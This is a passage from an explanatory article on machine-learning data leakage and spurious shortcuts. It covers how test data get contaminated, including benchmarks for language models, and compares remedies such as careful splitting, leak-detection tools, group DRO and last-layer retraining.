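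A random split of protein pairs leaks information because the same proteins, or very similar ones, appear in both training and test pairs. A test pair may closely resemble a training pair with a known answer. The model can also learn which proteins have many recorded partners. Suppose a well-studied protein appears in 100 pairs that bind and in ten randomly chosen pairs that don't. A model that predicts binding whenever this protein appears is right for 91% of those pairs, without using any information about the other protein.

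The researchers controlled partner numbers and sequence similarity separately. To study partner numbers, they scrambled the known interactions while keeping each protein's expected number of partners the same. The scrambled pairs have no biological meaning, so a model that still succeeds after training on them can't have learned which proteins fit together. To study similarity, they grouped the proteins so that training sequences had little in common with test sequences.

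"Cracking the black box of deep sequence-based protein–protein interaction prediction" concludes that, when the data were split randomly into training and test sets, the models learned only from sequence similarity and each protein's number of interaction partners. When the split minimised similarity between the two sets, performance fell to about chance. Simple methods that used similarity and partner numbers directly also did well on the random split, with a fraction of the computation.

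The second split alone could not have revealed the shortcut. A model has to recognise a protein before it can use its number of partners, so separating the proteins blocks both routes. The scrambled network was needed to show that the models were using how many partners each protein had.

### What explanation maps can show

All these experiments require someone to suspect a particular feature. An explanation map seems to avoid this requirement by colouring the parts of an image that most influenced a model's answer. A doctor might then notice that a pneumonia detector depends on the corner of the X-ray.

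In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanation methods can reveal that a model relies on a spurious signal. They planted artificial signals in images and trained models that demonstrably relied on those signals. They then tested explanation maps and two other methods, one based on human concepts and one that finds the most influential training examples. The methods did poorly when the user didn't know which signal to look for, especially if the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. The maps also sometimes suggested that a model relied on a planted signal when it did not.

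A saliency map shows which parts of an image influenced the model, but not what the model used there. If it highlights the lungs, the model may be responding to a sign of disease or to the contrast of a particular scanner. Zech's hospital detector could identify one institution from most regions of an image, each on its own, so a map had no single location to highlight. Maps are even less useful for detecting leakage. A model that has memorised a patient's X-ray may recognise it by the shape of the lungs, and the map would then highlight the lungs, just as a doctor would hope.

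Deleting the features that an accurate explanation identifies can still leave most of a shortcut in place. Verma's simple models give every word a weight, which shows which words matter most. These included "said" and the days of the week for real news, and "video" and "featured" for fake news. But deleting the 100 most influential words lowered F1 only from 0.981 to 0.960, and deleting 1,000 left it at 0.926, because no short list of words could capture the publishers' house style.

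Explanations are more useful for suggesting what to test in a further experiment. In the COVID-19 study, researchers swapped the markers that a map had highlighted, and the model's answer changed. Yan and colleagues did something similar inside Qwen by adjusting a few neurons in layer 18. On the benchmarks they considered contaminated, strengthening the neurons raised accuracy by 4.4% and weakening them lowered it by 3.8%. The clean benchmark showed no consistent pattern. They had chosen the neurons partly because they favoured the words of the correct answer, so strengthening them might help even without any memorised solution. The lack of a similar effect on the clean benchmark counts against that explanation, but the changes are small compared with the 21-point gain the study set out to explain.

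## Preventing each, and why one remedy does not serve for both

Experiments like those on the fake-news collection find faults after someone has built a dataset and trained a model. Preventing the faults usually takes less work. A team can prevent leakage by controlling what reaches the model before the test, but to prevent a shortcut, it has to change the data or the training so that relying on the spurious feature no longer helps.

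### Keeping test data out of training

For an ordinary dataset, most of the work is doing things in the right order:

1. Remove duplicates first, because a random split would put many of the copies on both sides. Exact copies are easy to find. For near copies, someone has to decide how similar is too similar.
2. Decide what counts as a new case. If the model will serve new patients, keep all of a patient's records on one side of the split. If it will make forecasts, take the test data from after the training data.
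3. Split before any other processing and put the test part away, so that nothing the team computes later can include a test row.
4. Fit every step on the training part alone, including the averages that fill gaps and the choice of features, and apply the result unchanged to the test part. A future patient's data will not have contributed to those averages either.
5. For each feature, write down when its value becomes known, and compare that with the moment of prediction. No split can replace this check, because an illegitimate feature gives away the answer on both sides.

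Splitting by date needs extra care when labels depend on later data. Suppose an analyst predicts each day whether a share price will rise over the next two days, trains on days 1 to 10, and tests on days 11 to 14. The labels for days 9 and 10 depend on prices in the test period, so the analyst should drop those days from training. If some training data come from after the test period, analysts often leave a gap between the test period and that data too, because the market may still be reacting to events from the test period.

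These rules reduce the effective amount of data. A thousand recordings from 20 people amount to only 20 independent cases for estimating how a model will do on new people. A team also has to know which rows belong together, and most collections of waste photographs didn't record this. Kapoor and Narayanan call the general problem hard because researchers often don't know how their cases depend on one another.

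### Forms and code checkers

Kapoor and Narayanan's model info sheet is a form with 21 questions. Someone with hundreds of features can justify a whole set at once, such as a person's location history. After trying the sheets on the four faulty civil-war papers, they concluded that the sheets would have exposed every leak, but this was an easy test because they already knew where the leaks were. Reviewers can't verify the answers without the code and data. A wrong answer may reassure them, though a specific false statement is easier to challenge than an omission.

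Software can detect some leakage automatically. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that traces data through a program without running it. The tool distinguishes operations that treat each row on its own, such as converting pounds to kilograms, from operations that combine rows, such as averaging a column. Only operations that combine rows can carry information from test rows into training rows, and the tool warns when they do. It also looks for rows that appear in both the training and test data, and for programs that use all their test data more than once.

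The researchers tested the tool on a sample of notebooks (files that mix code with its results) that they had labelled by hand. Of its 41 warnings, 40 were correct, but it missed 19 of the 59 leaks. People also find leaks hard to identify, and the researcher who labelled the notebooks initially got 7 of 100 wrong. In notebooks with leaky preprocessing, the leak and the training step were on average 293 lines apart.

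The tool doesn't analyze what the data mean, so it can't distinguish a split that ignores patients from any other split, or next month's diagnosis code from any other column. Yang and colleagues place bad splits, illegitimate features and shortcuts outside its scope.

Many programming libraries offer pipelines, which fit the preprocessing on training data automatically. Of the notebooks that used one, 18.1% still had leaky preprocessing, compared with 12.3% of all notebooks. People who use pipelines presumably do more preprocessing, but many of these notebooks also had some steps outside the pipeline.

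Newer tools check code for leaks as people or AI agents write it. *LeakageDetector* (AlOmar, DeMario and colleagues, 2025) describes an add-on for a Python editor that marks leaks and suggests corrections. AI agents that write machine-learning programs also introduce leaks. *MLE-STAR* (2025) presents an agent that extracts the preprocessing code from each program it writes and has a language model check and correct that code before the program runs.

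It is safest if the people who build a model never have the test data. For work under contract, Yang and colleagues suggest that an outside evaluator keep the data and score the finished model. The evaluator must know the data well enough to split them properly, run the model on its own machines so that the test items don't get out, and not repeatedly report scores to the builders. Withholding only the labels is not enough. In two Kaggle competitions that did this, more than 55% of the notebooks examined had leaky preprocessing, as entrants often merged the test items with the training data before processing both.

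### Protecting language-model benchmarks

Benchmark makers don't control what goes into a language model's training data. They can hide their questions, mark them or replace them.

After its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI called for more benchmarks that experts write privately, and admitted that this takes a lot of resources. Checking the tasks for SWE-bench Verified took more than 5,000 reviews, because three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. About 82 of the 500 tasks they kept still had serious faults. Anyone could have looked for these faults because the tasks were public, whereas outsiders have to trust the owner of a private benchmark.

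A private benchmark can also leak when it is used, because testing a model hosted on its developer's servers means sending the questions there. Keeping the questions private doesn't prevent soft contamination either, as the list-flattening exercise in MBPP showed.

Marking a public benchmark takes little effort. Its makers put a long random string, called a canary string, in every file, and developers delete any document containing it from their training data. This works only if every developer filters for the string and every copy keeps it. People who paste a question into a forum usually leave the string out, and the public code behind the SWE-bench tasks never had one. OpenAI also recommends password-protecting the files, which stops web crawlers but not people who repost what they have opened.

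Finding copies without a marker is much more work. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) checked 83 software benchmarks by automatically comparing about 1.7 trillion pairs of training and benchmark texts, and people then reviewed the likely matches. Such a search requires access to the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues also found that filters that look for shared text miss most reworded copies.

New questions avoid the need to search the training data. A question written after a model was trained can't be in that data, though a similar older problem may be. Writing good questions takes work, and more than 40% of the drafts for GSM1k had to be discarded. A yearly competition saves evaluators this work but supplies few problems. Once published, questions are new only for models trained earlier, so evaluators have to keep replacing them. A change in difficulty from one year to the next can then look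 like a change in ability.

A program can generate unlimited new questions with little effort, but models can learn the patterns in its questions, as Olmo 3 seems to have done with MuSR's murder mysteries. Testing on a new batch from the same program would not reveal this.

A control benchmark from another source can reveal scores inflated by leakage, unless the control has leaked too. HumanEval is a natural control for MBPP, but it would be useless for ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, which could reproduce nearly all of HumanEval from memory.

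Avoiding contamination doesn't guarantee a good test either. OpenAI found much less contamination in SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix, but too many of the tasks were broken.

### Collecting data that break the correlation

None of these measures affects a spurious correlation, which is in the data however carefully a team splits them. The most direct remedy is to collect data in which the feature doesn't predict the label. Researchers often study this with Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made by pasting photographs of birds onto other backgrounds. Its training images fall into four groups:

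| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The background indicates the right answer for 95% of these images. Researchers report a model's average accuracy and its worst-group accuracy, which is its lowest accuracy on any of the four groups.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) made versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background, and trained the same kind of network on each. Worst-group accuracy was 38.4% when the background always matched the bird, 73.8% when it matched 95% of the time, and 91.9% when it matched half the time, so ordinary training was enough when the data were balanced.

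Outside the laboratory, people collecting data have to find exceptions to the correlation, such as waterbirds on land or healthy patients at a hospital that treats mostly ill ones. Selecting better from existing images can also help. In *Mind the Tail* (2026), a model trained on a random selection of Waterbirds images had a worst-group accuracy of 52.3%, compared with 63.7% for one trained on a selection with a better mix of groups. The difficulty of the images also mattered. With the same mix, choosing difficult images gave 52.2% and choosing easy ones gave 64.0%.

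#### Several hospitals

The link between a spurious feature and the label tends to change when real-world data change, as Ye, Jiang and colleagues note in *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2026). Hospitals differ in their machines, patients and practices, so a team that tests its model at several hospitals has a good chance of finding one where the link fails.

Training on data from several hospitals is riskier. In Zech's study, combining two institutions with very different rates of pneumonia created the shortcut. A team that adds a hospital should therefore try to include a similar proportion of ill patients from each hospital, which may mean leaving out data that were expensive to collect.

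#### Counterfactual examples

A counterfactual example is a copy of a training example in which the spurious feature has changed and the label has not, such as the same waterbird pasted onto a forest. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five ways of correcting image models and found that one based on such examples, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, worked most consistently. In one of their datasets, the task is to recognise smiling faces, and nearly all the smiling faces carry a solid watermark. The method works like this:

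1. An image generator alters a picture of an unsmiling face, as little as possible, until the model classifies it as smiling.
2. A teacher looks at the altered picture. If the person now smiles, the model has used the right feature, and the method discards the picture.
3. If only the watermark has changed, the picture joins the training data with the label "not smiling".
4. The model trains on the enlarged dataset, and the process can start again.

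Most of the datasets were deliberately difficult, with only 1,000 images for training and validation. In the version where the feature matched the label 98% of the time, each kind of exception appeared in just eight training images. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation can work even without any exceptions, because it generates its own.

The experiment was easier than real use because the teacher was a second model that the researchers had trained on data without the spurious correlation. A hospital that needed the method wouldn't have such data, so it would have to ask doctors to judge the altered images. Tasks with many classes would also require many more of those images.

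### Training for the worst-off group

If a team can't change the data, it can change what training tries to minimise. Ordinary training minimises the average error, in which the 56 waterbirds on land hardly count. They make up 1.2% of the images, so a model that gets every one of them wrong loses only 1.2 points of accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues instead minimise the average error of the worst group, a method called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO:

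min over θ of max over *g* of (1/*n*_*g*) × the sum of ℓ(θ; *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) over all examples *i* in group *g*.

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, *n*_*g* is the number of training examples in group *g*, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. In practice, the algorithm gives each group a weight and keeps raising the weights of groups with large errors, so that their images have more influence on the next adjustment of the model.

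At first this helped only partly. A large network can memorise all its training images, including the 56 exceptions, which leaves the method no error to reduce in any group. On Waterbirds, the network reached 100% accuracy on every group in training but only 76.9% on the worst group of new images. The researchers had to limit memorisation by penalising large parameters or stopping training early. They also added *C*/√*n*_*g* to each group's error, where *C* is a constant and *n*_*g* is the number of training images in the group, because small groups are easier to memorise. The added term is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land. With careful tuning, worst-group accuracy reached 91.4%.

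Kirichenko and colleagues found a cheaper way. They took networks that had learned to rely on the background and tested them on birds against plain grey. Worst-group accuracy was about 94%, so the networks had learned to recognise the birds as well. The fault was mainly in the last layer, which weighs the features that the earlier layers compute. The researchers discarded that layer and trained a new one on images from the validation set (held-out data for tuning a model), with equal numbers from all four groups. Both methods greatly improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds:

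| Study and training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, ordinary | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Sagawa and colleagues, group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| Kirichenko and colleagues, ordinary | 98.1% | 74.9% |
| Kirichenko and colleagues, new last layer | 94.2% | 92.9% |

The studies used different ordinary models, so results are only comparable within each study. In both studies, average accuracy was about four points lower than with ordinary training. This average weights each group by its share of the training data, where the background predicts the label very well. Ordinary training is therefore the better choice if future photographs will have the same mix of groups.

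### What later tests found

These methods are still standard baselines. *SAGE* (2026) lists last-layer retraining at the same 92.9%, but takes that figure from the original study rather than a new run. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) reran several methods and got worst-group accuracies far from the published ones. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the paper retrained only the last layer, on features from a deliberately simple training setup, and used a different evaluation set. Still, the gap suggests that the published figures depend a lot on the setup.

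*Coverage-aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts* (2026) points out that group-robust methods train on the same four groups that the Waterbirds benchmark uses for scoring. A model can score well on all four and still rely on a feature that nobody thought to divide the images by.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated an earlier report that retraining a model's last layer helps even when the retraining data are as unbalanced as the original training set. They found no improvement in that case. Retraining did help when the groups in the data were better balanced, so someone still has to find enough exceptions to the spurious correlation.

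Group DRO doesn't work when the training set contains no exceptions to the spurious correlation. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) removed all 240 exceptions from the Waterbirds training set, and group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 82.2% to 27.6%. The only groups left were landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, and a model can classify both correctly by using the background.

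*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports worst-group accuracy above 90% under the same condition. Its method first trains the model to represent an object the same way regardless of the background. This requires no labelled exceptions, but it requires knowing that the background is the problem.

#### When nobody has labelled the groups

Group DRO requires a group label for every training image, and most datasets don't include these labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) compares methods that use group labels throughout training, only for validation, or not at all.

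Many methods identify likely exceptions by training an ordinary model and looking at its mistakes. Automatic feature reweighting, for example, gives each held-out example a weight proportional to e^(−γ*p*) within its class, where *p* is the model's probability for the correct label and γ is a setting. With γ = 4, a waterbird on land with *p* = 0.2 counts about 20 times as much as a waterbird on water with *p* = 0.95. Hill and colleagues found that this method works mainly by balancing the groups without using group labels.

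An example can also be difficult because it is blurred or mislabeled, and giving such an example more weight does not help. This may partly explain why difficult images were a poor choice in *Mind the Tail*.

Group labels are also hard to avoid when choosing a method's settings. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, nearly all methods use labelled groups for this, even those that train without them, and a team with such labels would do better to use them in training too. Delzer and Bender tested what happens when exceptions are scarce. In the version with the 98% correlation, the validation set had only two images of each kind of exception, so a model's accuracy on either kind could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which is far too coarse for choosing between settings. An automatic tool for finding the groups also performed poorly when the spurious feature was complex, such as a person's gender,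 rather than simple, such as a watermark.

### Why the remedies do not transfer

| Remedy | Effect on leakage | Effect on shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting every step on training data only | Closes one route | None |
| Secret test from the same source | Keeps its items out of training | None, and the score hides them |
| Balanced data | None, and copying rare cases before the split adds a leak | Removes the reason to use the feature |
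| Group-robust training | None | Reduces reliance on features that someone has listed |
| Testing at a new site | Memorised items don't help | Exposes those that fail there |

Keeping a test set private protects it from contamination, but the test can still favour the worse model. Suppose a private test set for Waterbirds had the same mix of groups as the training data. A model that looked only at the background would misclassify every waterbird on land, yet it would score 95.0% and beat the group DRO model, which scored 93.5%.

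Collecting more images from the same source wouldn't solve this. Ten times as many would include 560 waterbirds on land, which might help a network learn about birds, but the background would still predict the bird type correctly 95% of the time. Using less data can work better. Kirichenko and colleagues list a method that trains on equal numbers from each group, which leaves at most 224 of the 4,795 images. Its worst-group accuracy was 89.1%, compared with 74.9% for ordinary training on all of them.

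Training for the worst group doesn't make a leaked test valid. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary network scored 100% on every group of images it had trained on, but 60.0% on the worst group of new ones. Suppose 20% of the test images in each group had leaked, and the model with 97.0% average and 63.7% worst-group accuracy remembered all their labels. By the earlier formula, its average would rise to 97.6% and its worst-group accuracy to 71.0%. This partial leak would be more misleading than a full one, because the gap would shrink by almost seven points and the model would seem to rely less on the background.

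A remedy for shortcuts can cause leakage. If a team makes counterfactual copies before splitting its data, the same bird can appear on water in the training set and on land in the test set. The team should split the data first and alter only the training images.

A shifted test needs to be kept out of the training data, like any other test. The HANS sentences have been public since 2019, so a model trained on web text may have seen them, and a good score no longer proves that it has stopped relying on shared words. Repairing a model with a shifted test has the same effect as a leak, because the test items become training data. Kirichenko and colleagues avoided this by training the new last layer on the validation images and scoring the model on separate test images.

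Splitting by person or site is the main exception, since it can expose both faults. If a team holds out a whole hospital for testing, the model can't benefit from having memorised that hospital's patients, or from a link between hospital and illness that exists only among the other hospitals. A drop in the score doesn't show which fault was responsible, but it helps to compare a random split, a split by patient and a split by hospital. If the score is lower with the split by patient than with the random split, and every hospital is on both sides, that suggests leakage. A further fall with the split by hospital suggests a shortcut or ordinary differences between patients. None of the three splits will expose a shortcut that works at every hospital, such as recognising a collapsed lung by the patient's chest tube.
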